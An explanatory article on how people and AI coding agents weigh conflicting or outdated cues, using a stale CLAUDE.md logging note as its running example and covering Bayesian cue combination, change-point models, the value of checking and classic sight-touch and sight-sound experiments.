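# How People and AI Agents Resolve Conflicting and Outdated Cues

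## What cues are, and how they come to conflict or go out of date

People and AI agents often have to act on two sources of information that disagree, and sometimes one of them used to be right but no longer is. Suppose a small software project tracks stock in a warehouse, and its folder includes CLAUDE.md, a file of notes that programmers write for the AI agents working on the code. One line reads "Report warnings and status messages with print()." Print is the simplest way for a program to display a message on the screen. But when goods arrive, the module inventory.py reports them through a logger, which adds a time and a level of urgency to each message and can store it in a file. Every other module uses the logger too. A user now asks an AI agent to add a feature. The user doesn't mention messages, but the new code has to produce some, so the agent must use either print or the logger.

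*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports an experiment on mismatches like this one and describes how they arise. A team moves its code from print to logging but leaves in the notes an old line that was true when it was written. New messages sent with print may never reach the log where the team looks for them. That is a nuisance, but other mismatches can do more damage. If the notes call for amounts of money as decimal numbers and the code stores whole cents, then 19.99 and 1999 stand for the same price, and a program that mixes the two can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

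### The basic terms

A cue is any signal that a person, an animal or an AI agent can use to judge how things are or what to do. The term comes from research on perception, where it usually means any signal or piece of information that reflects the state of the environment (Martin, 2016, *Language Processing as Cue Integration*). Martin's example is a parent trying to catch a screaming toddler. The parent can tell where the child is from two cues: the child's visible movement and the changing difference between the times at which the screams reach each ear. Similarly, the line in CLAUDE.md and the code in inventory.py are cues to the project's conventions. For agents that take instructions, the definition has to be slightly broader, because a request is a signal about what somebody wants and only loosely a signal about the environment.

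Two cues conflict when they support answers that cannot both be right or actions that cannot both be carried out. Many cues differ without conflicting. For example, an agent can follow both a note about print and a note about storing money in cents, because they concern separate matters.

The weight of a cue is its share of influence on the final judgement. Researchers can measure it by making cues conflict on purpose. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, a paper on depth perception, the experimenters built a small, constant conflict into cues that people received together, and calculated the weights from people's judgements. Suppose one cue puts an object at 100 centimetres, the other puts it at 110, and a viewer's judgements centre on 103. If the weights add up to one, the first cue has a weight of 0.7 and the second has a weight of 0.3.

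Reliability is how closely a cue tracks the truth. *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* gives an exact definition for noisy measurements. If a cue's estimates of a property are normally distributed around the true value with variance σ², the cue's reliability is 1/σ². A distance estimate with a standard deviation (σ) of 2 centimetres has a reliability of 1/4, and doubling the standard deviation to 4 centimetres cuts the reliability to a quarter of that, 1/16. Reliability depends on circumstances. *Neural correlates of multisensory reliability and perceptual weights emerge at early latencies* points out that sight becomes unreliable in fog or dim light, and hearing in loud places. Nobody could easily calculate a variance for a line in a notes file, so for written cues "reliability" keeps the looser sense of how closely the cue tracks the truth.

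A cue's reliability is how well it matches the world, and its weight is how much it influences whoever is judging. Someone can give a lot of weight to a cue that deserves very little, and much of the research on cue conflict examines how far weight differs from reliability.

A cue is stale, or outdated, when it was correct when recorded but is wrong now because the world has changed. A cue that was wrong from the start is not stale. Age alone does not make a cue stale either, since a fifty-year-old note of a mountain's height is probably still good, while a five-minute-old note of who is in the room may not be. The formula above assumes that estimates scatter around the present value of X, and stale cues break that assumption, however precise they are. For example, a sharp photograph of a clock can be read to the minute, but it doesn't show the current time.

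Authority is a source's standing to give instructions, which is separate from whether its statements are true. If a manager sends an employee to a meeting in room 4, the employee should go, but the room may still be occupied. A thermometer is often accurate but has no authority to give instructions. AI companies have had to make authority explicit. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models and from users, and that each instruction has an authority level because these instructions can conflict. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

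### Three reasons why cues disagree

Sometimes cues disagree because of noise. *Sensory cue-combination in the context of newly learned categories* uses the example of a morning drink running into a mug. The drinker can locate the stream by sight and by sound. Perfect senses would give the same position for both, but real senses are imprecise, so the stream may look slightly to the left of where it sounds. Since both cues carry some information about the position of the same stream, the sensible response is to average them, with more weight on the more reliable one. Averaging partly cancels independent errors, while discarding a cue would lose the information it carries.

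Cues can also disagree because the world has changed since one of them was recorded. If a bus that used to leave at 8:10 now leaves at 8:30, a passenger who has both the old timetable and the new one gains nothing by averaging them, since no bus leaves at 8:20. The right response is to discard the old cue, at least on the point that has changed, though the old timetable may still be right about where the bus stops. Mixing old and new also fails for the project's messages, because a module that uses print for half of them and the logger for the other half matches neither the notes nor the code.

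Finally, cues can conflict because two sources want different things. The company behind a customer service assistant wants every answer in English, and a customer asks for French. Neither is mistaken, so more evidence won't settle the conflict. Averaging the requests would produce a reply half in each language, which neither asked for. Discarding the older request doesn't work in general either, because a later request from someone without authority doesn't cancel an earlier instruction. The agent has to work out who has authority over which matters, and the companies that train models address this by ranking the sources.

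Cues can conflict without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes what staff found in records of their own use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the standing instructions, the stored guides and the user's own words came from different places.

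All three kinds of disagreement can look the same at first. Two thermometer readings of 19 and 21 degrees, taken an hour apart, may differ because the thermometer is poor or because the room has warmed up. Averaging them makes sense if the thermometer is poor, but if the room has warmed up, only the later reading should be used. Wishes change too. If the same customer asks for French at nine o'clock and English at ten, the earlier request is out of date, and there is no need to compare authority.

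The warehouse project is probably a case of change, but the agent cannot be sure from the two cues alone. Perhaps the team decided last week to go back to print, wrote the line in CLAUDE.md as the new policy, and has not yet updated the old modules. In that case the notes are the newer cue and the code is out of date. It would help to check the dates in the project's version history, ask somebody, or know what kind of sentence the line is.

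### Descriptions and directives

Notes files contain two kinds of statement, descriptions and directives, which Xu and Wu illustrate with one example each. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, and anyone can check it by opening the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a directive, a rule about what to do before saving a set of changes to the project's history. Reading the code cannot show a directive to be true or false. If nobody on the team had run the tests for a month, they would have broken the rule without refuting it.

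When a description doesn't match the world, the description is at fault and somebody should correct it, but when conduct doesn't match a directive, the conduct is at fault. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

Directives still depend on facts. Nobody can follow a rule to run the tests if there are no tests. Xu and Wu found an example in the public code of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. For 24 days, a notes file there included an instruction for agents to update a document that had already been deleted. The reason for such an instruction may still hold, but nobody can follow it, as a look at the folder would show.

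A statement's grammar doesn't reliably show whether it is a description or an instruction. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a primer from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, gives "we use yarn, not npm" as a typical line for a notes file. Yarn and npm are two programs that install the libraries a project depends on. The line is a description that a reader can check against the project's files, but it is also plainly meant to stop the next person from using npm. "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but as Xu and Wu point out, it may only describe how the code looked when someone wrote the line. When the code changes, that description becomes false, but the line still reads as a command.

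Official advice mixes instructions with statements of fact. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the documentation for these files in Claude Code, recommends concrete wording and gives as examples both "Run `npm test` before committing" and "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`". The second becomes wrong if somebody moves the handlers, while the instruction to run tests can still apply.

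One way to classify a mixed sentence is to ask what its writer would do on learning that it doesn't match the code. The sentence was a description if the writer would correct it, and a directive if they would correct the code instead. Xu and Wu trace three notes files that became outdated in Codex CLI and in Supabase, a database platform, and in all three cases the maintainers changed the file to match the code. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and a team in the middle of a planned migration might well change the code to match the file.

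### What reaches an AI agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An AI agent is an LLM that acts through tools, such as file editing, search or a command line. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In each round, the model produces an output, such as a request to open inventory.py. The surrounding software opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input, and the model produces its next output. The loop continues until the model gives a final reply.

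Everything the model has before it when it produces an output is its context. Apart from what it absorbed in training, which ends at some date and can itself be outdated, the context is all it has to go on. It cannot glance at the project to see whether something has changed. It has to call a tool, and then it has one more piece of text. The main parts of the context differ in who writes them and in how they go stale:

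| Part of the context | Who writes it | When it reaches the model | How it can go stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions | The company that deploys the model | Before the conversation | The product changes and the instructions stay the same |
| User messages | The person using the agent | During the conversation | The user changes a plan after describing it |
| Instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | Usually the project's programmers | Mostly at the start of a session | The code changes and the file does not |
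| Tool output, such as the contents of a file | The tool | Whenever the agent uses a tool | Somebody edits the file after the agent has opened it |
| Saved memory | Often the agent itself, in earlier sessions | At the start of a later session, or when the agent opens its notes | Things change between sessions |

The parts also reach the model in different forms. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md as a user message directly after the system prompt, and according to Xu and Wu it adds a preamble telling the model that "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Anthropic, however, does not promise strict compliance in its documentation. Codex CLI also puts AGENTS.md in a user message and marks the content as instructions. The code in inventory.py reaches the model as tool output, and only if the agent opens the file. The two cues in the warehouse project concern the same convention, but the model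 receives one as an instruction and the other as information.

Saved memory is harder to classify. Claude Code keeps notes on things like build commands and a user's preferences, and loads up to 200 lines of them at the start of each session. A note that a user likes short answers is evidence of what the user wants, but the user may have changed their mind since it was saved. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October revision added a subsection on how models should use memories and other contextual evidence to understand what people intend.

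An AI agent may receive contradictory instructions from the system prompt, the user or several instruction files, which call for actions it cannot combine. Claude Code, for instance, joins all the CLAUDE.md files it finds from the top folder down to the working folder, and Anthropic warns that if two rules in them contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. An agent may also rely on outdated documentation, as in the warehouse project, where a description of the past may still be worded as an instruction and carry the same authority.

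The last situation involves observations and traces left over from earlier work. For example, an agent runs tests that fail, a colleague then fixes the fault, and the failure report stays in the agent's context. Or an agent finds a half-finished file and a to-do list that look like work in progress but come from a session that ended days ago. These leftovers may contain no instructions, in which case ranking them by authority does not help. The agent has to judge whether they are still current, and the surest way is usually to check again.

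## Theory: what an ideal observer does with conflicting and ageing cues

An ideal observer is an imaginary reasoner that makes the best possible use of its cues, where "best" is defined by a criterion such as the smallest average error. It also needs to know how noisy the cues are and how often the world changes. Researchers work out what such an observer would do and then compare people, animals or machines with it. Landy, Banks and Knill (2011) point out in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* that when a subject falls short of the ideal, the experimenters may have misdescribed the task, or the subject may be adapted to a different one.

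### Averaging two noisy cues

Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity s and give the readings x₁ and x₂. Their errors are independent and Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), average out to zero, and have variances σ₁² and σ₂². The observer gives the first reading a weight of w and the second the rest:

ŝ = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

Both readings are right on average, so the mixture is too, whatever w is. That leaves the observer free to choose the w that gives the smallest variance. The variances of independent errors add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

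V = w²·σ₁² + (1 − w)²·σ₂²

V is lowest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which happens when w·σ₁² = (1 − w)·σ₂². Solving for w gives

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

So each cue's weight is its reliability divided by the total reliability. Substituting this w into V shows that the reliability of the combined estimate is the sum of the two cues' reliabilities, 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

With variances of 1 and 4, the reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than the good instrument's variance of 1. Equal weights would give 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, so a plain average would be worse than ignoring the poor instrument.

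An observer could also use one cue at a time, relying on the good instrument in 80% of cases and on the poor one in the rest. Over many trials its answers would look as if it used the right weights. But Ernst (2006) explains in *A Bayesian view on multimodal cue integration* that such switching doesn't reduce the variance. In the example, switching gives a variance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, twice that of proper averaging. To find out whether somebody combines two cues, experimenters therefore have to measure the scatter of the answers as well as the weights.

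Many written cues have no scale on which to average. The project in the earlier example uses either print or the logger. For such cases Landy and colleagues give a more general rule, which multiplies probabilities where the simple rule averages numbers:

P(s | both cues) ∝ P(s) × P(cue 1 | s) × P(cue 2 | s)

P(s) is the prior, the probability of s before seeing either cue, and the other two terms are the probabilities of getting each cue if s is true. Suppose notes like the one in CLAUDE.md are right 70% of the time, code is a correct guide to the convention 90% of the time, and the observer considered print and the logger equally likely beforehand. If print is the convention, the note is right and the code is misleading, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If the logger is the convention, the note is wrong and the code is right, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability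 that the logger is the convention is therefore 0.27/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.79. The observer still follows the code, but with less confidence than the 0.9 it would have had without the note.

### Shared errors and biased cues

The derivation assumed that the errors are independent. If they aren't, the second cue adds less than it seems to. Wolf, Bergmann Tiest and Drewing (2018), in *A mass-density model can account for the size-weight illusion*, discuss a natural case. A person can judge how heavy an object is from its mass and from its density, but has to work out the density partly from the mass, so an error about the mass gets into both estimates. They give the best weight for two cues with reliabilities r₁ and r₂ whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

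w₁ = (r₁ − ρ√(r₁r₂)) / (r₁ + r₂ − 2ρ√(r₁r₂))

For variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.75/0.75 = 1, so the weaker cue should get no weight. An observer who wrongly assumes independence and keeps the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 believes the combined variance is 0.8. It is actually 1.12, which is worse than the variance of the better cue alone.

The extreme case is copying. If ten documents repeat a sentence from one source, together they are only as reliable as that sentence, but an observer who treats them as independent will estimate the variance at a tenth of its true value. This can easily happen in a software project, where a line from one notes file is often copied into several others.

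Bias causes a different problem. Suppose the weaker cue still has a variance of 4 but also reads too high by b on average. With a weight of 0.2, it shifts the combined estimate by 0.2b, and the mean squared error becomes 0.8 + 0.04b². Once b exceeds about 2.2, the observer would do better to use the good cue alone. More readings from the biased instrument make the estimate worse, because the cue's variance falls, its weight rises and the estimate moves closer to the wrong value. An observer who knows the bias can subtract it, as people do with a watch they know is five minutes fast.

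A stale cue is biased by an amount the observer doesn't know, and the weighting formula would give it more weight the more precisely it described the past.

### Do the cues concern the same thing?

The formula for the combined variance doesn't include the gap between the readings. If two thermometers read 20 and 90 degrees, the formula gives the same variance as if the same two thermometers read 20 and 21. In practice, a person who saw readings of 20 and 90 would suspect that the thermometers were in different places. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (Ghosh and Butler, 2026) traces the problem to the assumption in simple weighting that both cues come from one source. Because of this assumption, simple weighting can't account for what happens when the cues are far apart.

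Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, drop that assumption. Their observer sees a flash, hears a sound and has to say where each came from. Either one event caused both (C = 1) or two separate events did (C = 2). The observer starts with a prior probability of a common cause, p, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(C = 1 | x₁, x₂) = p·L₁ / (p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₂)

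L₁ is the probability density of getting these two readings from one cause, and L₂ is the density of getting them from two unrelated causes. To find L₁, the observer calculates how likely a single source would be to produce both readings at each possible position, then averages over the positions. *Crowding results from optimal integration of visual targets with contextual information* gives the formula for Gaussian cues. It has the squared gap between the readings in a negative exponent, so L₁ falls rapidly as the gap grows.

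With the same variances of 1 and 4, if there is one cause, the gap between the readings comes only from noise, so it has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. A gap of 10 would be extremely unlikely. If there are two causes, each somewhere in a wide region with a standard deviation of 10, the typical gap is about 14 and a gap of 10 is ordinary. The table shows the result when p is 0.5, the precise cue reads 0 (the centre of the region) and the other cue reads somewhere to the right of it.

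| Reading of the weaker cue | Probability of a common cause | Best estimate of where the weaker cue's source is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 9.6 |

When the weaker cue reads 2, the precise cue pulls the estimate most of the way to zero. When the weaker cue reads 10, the precise cue has almost no influence, and the small remaining shift comes from the prior expectation that things are near the centre. Because the precise cue's influence changes with the weaker cue's reading, no fixed pair of weights could reproduce this column.

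*Forced Fusion in Multisensory Heading Estimation* points out that an observer whose prior probability of a common cause is close to 1 still differs from one who always combines the cues. In the example, with p = 0.99, the posterior probability of a common cause is 0.94 when the weaker cue reads 6 but 0.03 when it reads 10. Only an observer with a prior of exactly 1 combines the cues whatever their values.

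How large a gap between two readings must be to suggest separate causes also depends on the noise. *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies* contrasts the Bayesian rule with a simpler one that accepts a common cause whenever two readings lie within a fixed distance of each other. The simpler rule treats a six-unit gap the same way whether the instruments are crude or precise.

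Chan, Stiles and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot*, list three ways the observer can turn the probability into an answer. It can average the combined and separate estimates, weighting each by its probability, as in the last column of the table. It can select the more probable explanation. Or it can choose between the explanations at random, in proportion to their probabilities.

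The best estimate depends on how errors are penalized. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, Landy and colleagues show that the best estimate is the mean of the probability distribution. If only an exactly correct answer is rewarded, it is the most probable value. The two are the same for a single bell curve. But *Setting up for failure* (2025) notes that separated cues typically produce a distribution with two peaks, one for combining the cues and one for keeping them apart. The mean can then fall between the peaks, at an improbable value. This keeps the average squared error low but is a poor choice when the answer must be exactly right.

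This model fits people's judgements of flashes and sounds well. However, *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* (Liu, Holland and colleagues, 2026) found that its usual assumptions of constant noise and a Gaussian prior are too simple to describe people's behaviour.

*Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that also uses causal inference. It works out the direction of sounds with microphones and a camera. When the camera found a possible source for a sound, the sound actually came from outside the picture about two thirds of the time. Using the microphones alone, the system was wrong by 30.4 degrees on average. Always combining the sound with the nearest suitable object raised the error to 61.5 degrees, because the system attributed sounds from behind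 the camera to things in front of it. With causal inference, the error was 29.5 degrees.

So causal inference avoided the worst errors but was less than a degree more accurate than ignoring the camera. It was also too reluctant to combine the cues when the source of a sound was visible. For those sounds, always combining cut the error to 12.7 degrees, while causal inference cut it only to 25.4. One likely reason is that the system overestimated the accuracy of its hearing, and an observer needs to know how reliable its cues are to judge correctly whether they belong together. The system assumed a typical hearing error of 14.7 degrees, but on these sounds hearing was off by 28, so it must have treated many ordinary hearing errors as evidence of a separate source.

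The same reasoning applies to old records. The line about print in CLAUDE.md reflects the project on the day somebody wrote it, while the code reflects the project today. If the project hasn't changed in between, the two cues share a cause and can support each other; otherwise they have separate causes. The observer therefore needs a model of how the world changes, and gradual and sudden change lead to quite different advice.

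### Gradual drift

The Kalman filter is the standard tool for estimating quantities that drift gradually, such as the temperature of a room or a person's weight. It increases the uncertainty of its estimate between readings. When a reading arrives, it averages the reading with the estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

Let the true value take a random step with a variance of q in each unit of time, up or down with equal probability. A record that had a variance of R when somebody made it then has this variance after t steps, as a guide to the present:

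R + q·t

With R = 1 and q = 0.5, the record's variance after six steps is 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4. On the first day, the record and another reading of variance 1 would each have had a weight of 0.5. Six steps later, the record's weight against a fresh reading of variance 1 is only 0.2. The combined variance is 0.8, as in the earlier example with variances 1 and 4.

The filter usually expresses this as a correction to the old estimate:

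new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

The Kalman gain, K, is the weight given to the new reading. It equals the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the new reading's variance, which here is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The gain falls as the observer's uncertainty falls, as *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* describes. If the world never changed, the gain would shrink towards zero and new readings would eventually make almost no difference. Drift prevents this, and with q = 0.5 and a new reading at every step, the gain settles at 0.5. The latest reading then has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the one before that 1/8, and so on.

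Under drift, an old record loses weight gradually but never becomes completely worthless. After 100 steps, the record in the example would have a variance of 51 and a weight of about 0.02 against a fresh reading. How fast this happens depends on the subject. For the height of a mountain, q is practically zero. The calculation assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, but prices tend to rise. The prices in an old list are therefore probably too low, and a reader should first raise them by the usual inflation and then allow for uncertainty.

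### Abrupt change

Timetables, office-holders and coding conventions mostly stay the same for a while and then change abruptly. The moment of such a change is called a change point, and the probability of one in each time step is the hazard rate, h. If h is 5%, the probability that a record is still valid falls below a half after 14 steps and is about 0.36 (0.95²⁰) after 20.

A probability of 0.36 is not a weight of 0.36. The record is either as good as on the day it was made or useless, and any weight in between is too low for a valid record and too high for an outdated one. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, give the exact principle: if each jump leads to a new value that has nothing to do with the old one, then only the data since the last change help to predict the next observation. An observer who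 knew when the last change happened would average everything after it and throw away everything before. (Real changes are often partial, and then the principle applies only to the part that changed.)

Usually the observer doesn't know when the last change was, but a fresh reading can help it judge whether an old record is still valid. Suppose a 20-step-old record puts a price at 10, with a variance of 1, and a new price could be anything between 0 and 40. Before any fresh reading, the probability that the record is still valid is 0.36. If a new reading, also with a variance of 1, comes out at 11, that probability rises to 0.83, because an unrelated new price would rarely land so close to the old one. Averaging the two to about 10.5 is then reasonable. If the reading is 20, the probability that the record is still valid is less than one in a billion, and the observer should drop the record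 rather than average the two to 15, a price that neither supports.

Intermediate readings leave it uncertain whether the record is valid. At a reading of 13, the probability that it is valid is 0.40, and an observer who wants a small squared error should average the estimates from the two explanations, weighted by their probabilities. When no compromise is possible, as with print and the logger or two departure times, the observer has to pick one option or find out more.

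To do all this perfectly with a stream of readings, the observer in Wilson and colleagues' model tracks the run length, which is the number of steps since the last change. At each step the run length either grows by one, with probability 1 − h, or drops to zero, with probability h. The observer holds a probability for every possible run length, makes a prediction for each, and weights the predictions by those probabilities. The list of possible run lengths grows with every observation, so researchers look for rules that need less computation but come close to the same result.

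The simplest is the delta rule, which has the same form as the Kalman correction but a constant learning rate, α:

new belief = old belief + α × (observation − old belief)

Wilson and colleagues show why a constant learning rate fails, using an invented share whose price varies around $10 and then jumps to vary around $20, perhaps after a court case. With α = 0.2, the belief is steady before the jump but adjusts far too slowly after it. If each new price were exactly $20, the belief would be only $16.72 after five days. With α = 0.9, it would reach $19 after one day, but in quiet periods it would follow every random movement, and its variance would be about seven times as large as with α = 0.2.

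The solution is to let the learning rate change. Jepma, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, use a model with two ingredients. One is the change-point probability, Ω, the probability that the world has just changed. The other is the relative uncertainty, τ, which expresses how unsure the observer already was about the current state. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* gives the formula that combines them:

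α = Ω + τ × (1 − Ω)

If a change is certain, Ω is 1, α is 1, and the observer abandons the old belief for the new observation. If a change is out of the question, α equals τ, and the observer averages as usual. Bayes' rule supplies Ω:

Ω = h·U / (h·U + (1 − h)·N)

N is the probability density of the observation if nothing has changed, and U is its density if the world has jumped to a new value.

Suppose the belief is 10 and rests on four observations, each with a variance of 1. Its variance is then 0.25, and τ is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. Suppose also that h is 5% and that new values can again fall anywhere between 0 and 40. An observation of 11 gives an Ω of less than 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.20, so the belief moves to 10.2. An observation of 14 gives an Ω of 0.69 and a learning rate of 0.75, so the belief moves to 13. After an observation of 20, the learning rate is almost 1. The new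 belief then rests on a single observation, so τ rises to 0.5, then falls as more observations come in.

A surprise doesn't always mean that something has changed. If a price is occasionally mistyped, the formula for Ω needs a third possibility, and the observer should often wait for a second odd reading. According to *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* (Moens and Zénon, 2019), a surprising event is probably an accident if the observer believes the world is steady, but a single surprise can be reason enough to start again if the observer believes the world is volatile.

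An observer that never forgets does badly when the world changes. If something has succeeded 50 times and failed twice, and then starts to fail every time, an observer that weights all outcomes equally will need 49 more failures to judge failure more likely than success. Multiplying the old counts by a factor slightly below 1 at every step limits the memory. A factor of 0.9 gives an effective memory of 10 observations, and 0.99 gives 100. A longer memory improves estimates while the world is stable but slows recovery after a change.

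In this model, forgetting means returning to the initial prior, which is what the observer believed before it had any data. Doubting an old record therefore moves the observer back toward that prior, not toward the opposite of what the record says. For example, someone who finds a two-year-old note saying the key is under the mat, and thinks the key has probably moved, has learned very little about where it is now.

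### Acting, checking or asking

The observer can often get another cue, for example by opening a file, looking at the clock or asking somebody. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the possible gains and losses. Landy and colleagues define the best action as the one with the highest expected gain, which is the sum of its gains in each possible state of the world, each multiplied by the probability of that state.

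Suppose the observer's better guess is right with a probability of 0.7, an error costs 10 and a check costs 1. The unit could be minutes of work. Acting on the guess loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. If the check always reveals the truth, checking loses 1, so the observer should check. In general, a conclusive check is worth its price when

cost of checking < probability of error × cost of an error

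With these losses, the observer should check whenever it is less than 90% sure. At 95%, the expected loss from acting is only 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1 from checking. An imperfect check can still be worthwhile. If it leaves a 10% chance of error, the total expected loss is 1 + 1 = 2, compared with 3 for acting without checking.

The same calculation applies to asking a person, but asking usually carries a larger loss than checking because it interrupts someone and may delay the work. If the loss from asking is 4 in the example, the observer should check if it can and otherwise act on its guess. But asking can settle questions that inspection can't. The warehouse project's code shows what the programmers have done so far, but only the programmers can say whether they plan to go back to print.

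A check has no value if its result couldn't change what the observer does. For example, an agent adding a feature that produces no messages has no reason to find out whether the project uses print or the logger.

It can also be right to act on the less probable answer if one mistake is worse than the other. For example, a passenger might think the bus leaves at 8:30 with a probability of 0.7 and at 8:10 with a probability of 0.3. Arriving too early loses 20 minutes and missing the bus loses 60. Arriving at 8:30 therefore loses 18 minutes on average and arriving at 8:10 loses 14, so the passenger should arrive at 8:10. In a more drastic example from Landy and colleagues, someone throwing a ball as close as possible to the edge of a cliff can aim using the best estimate of the distance, but someone walking towards the edge blindfolded should also take the uncertainty of the estimate into account.

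All of this depends on the observer's probabilities being well calibrated. An observer that is right 70% of the time but believes it is right 95% of the time will expect to lose 0.5 by acting, so it will skip the check and lose 3 on average.

### What the theory leaves out

Every formula here ranks cues by how well they track the truth, not by the authority of their sources. The company's request for English and the customer's request for French are not noisy measurements of one correct language, so comparing their variances makes no sense.

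The theory can still help an observer estimate facts about an instruction, such as whether it really comes from the customer, what the customer meant, and whether the customer still wants the same thing an hour later. But even an observer who knew all this with certainty might not know whose wishes to follow. Calculating expected gain doesn't settle that either, because somebody must first decide whose gains and losses to count.

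## Experiments on people: cues that conflict

The weighting formula assumes that the observer knows how noisy each cue is. Experimenters usually compare a real person with the ideal observer by using the cue-conflict method. They first test each cue alone to measure its noise, use the results to predict the weights, and then present both cues with a small disagreement between them. They infer the weights the person actually used from where the person's judgement falls between the two cues.

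### Sight and touch

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, at the University of California, Berkeley, used this method on sight and touch. Their four participants judged the height of a ridge, a raised bar on a flat background. They saw a three-dimensional image of the ridge, made of random dots, in a mirror that hid their right hand beneath it. The index finger and thumb of that hand were attached to two force-feedback devices, which pushed back as a solid object would when the fingers closed on the ridge. The experimenters could therefore set the seen and felt heights separately.

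In each trial the participant examined two ridges, one after the other, for a second each, and said which was taller. The standard ridge was 55 millimetres tall, and the height of the other varied. Nobody told the participants whether they were right.

Ernst and Banks first tested each sense alone. They defined the threshold as the difference in height at which participants called the taller ridge taller 84% of the time. The threshold for touch was about 4.7 millimetres. To make sight less reliable, they added noise at four levels by shifting the dots randomly in depth. The visual threshold rose from about 2.2 millimetres with no noise to about 11 at the highest level. Sight was thus roughly twice as precise as touch without noise and less than half as precise with the most noise.

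Thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations of the underlying estimates, so their squares can replace the variances in the weighting formula:

predicted visual weight = (touch threshold)² / ((touch threshold)² + (visual threshold)²)

With the rounded thresholds above, the predictions for the two extremes are:

| Visual noise | Threshold by sight | Threshold by touch | Predicted visual weight | Predicted threshold with both |
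|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 mm | 4.7 mm | 0.82 | 2.0 mm |
| Highest level | 11 mm | 4.7 mm | 0.15 | 4.3 mm |

Then came the conflicts. Participants now saw and felt both ridges. In one ridge the seen and felt heights were equal, and in the other they differed by up to 6 millimetres around an average of 55. Suppose the conflicting ridge looks 58 millimetres high and feels 52. The experimenters pair it with consistent ridges of many heights and find the height that the participant calls taller exactly half the time. This is the point of subjective equality, the height that the conflicting ridge seems to have. If it is 58, the participant relied on sight alone, and if it is 52, on touch alone. For anything in between,

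visual weight = (point of subjective equality − felt height) / (seen height − felt height)

so a point of subjective equality of 56.5 means a visual weight of 4.5/6, or 0.75.

The observed weights were close to the predicted ones. As the noise increased, the point of subjective equality moved from the seen height towards the felt height. The noise level changed randomly from trial to trial, so participants must have set their weights within the one-second presentation. When participants used both senses, their thresholds were also close to the predictions, which rules out simple switching between the senses.

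Earlier experiments had suggested a fixed ranking of the senses. When people felt a square while looking at it through a lens that made it seem rectangular, they perceived a rectangle, which psychologists called visual capture. The Berkeley result explains visual capture as weighting when sight is much more precise than touch. People don't need to calculate variances to weight the senses this way. Ernst and Banks suggested that the brain could produce the right weights by multiplying the responses of two groups of nerve cells, one for sight and one for touch, in which each cell responds most strongly to a certain height. A noisy image spreads the visual response over many heights, so the product peaks closer to the felt height.

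The precision gain is harder to test than the weights because it is small. In the table, adding touch to clear sight lowers the threshold only from 2.2 to 2.0 millimetres, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. Even when both senses are equally precise, which is when the gain is largest, the threshold falls by only 29%.

### Sight and sound

Ventriloquism was another supposed case of capture, since the voice seems to come from the puppet's moving mouth. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, tested whether reliability could explain it. Observers saw brief blobs of light on a large screen, heard clicks, or got both at once, and said which of two presentations was further left.

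When people located the click alone, their estimates had a standard deviation of about 6 degrees. For the blobs alone, it ranged from about 1 degree for the smallest to about 20 for one blurred across most of the screen. The formula therefore gives sight a weight of 0.97 with the small blob and 0.08 with the large one. To create conflicts, Alais and Burr moved the blob up to 5 degrees to one side and the click equally far to the other. The perceived position followed the light when the blob was small, stayed near the middle when it was medium-sized, and followed the click when it was most blurred, which reversed the usual ventriloquist effect.

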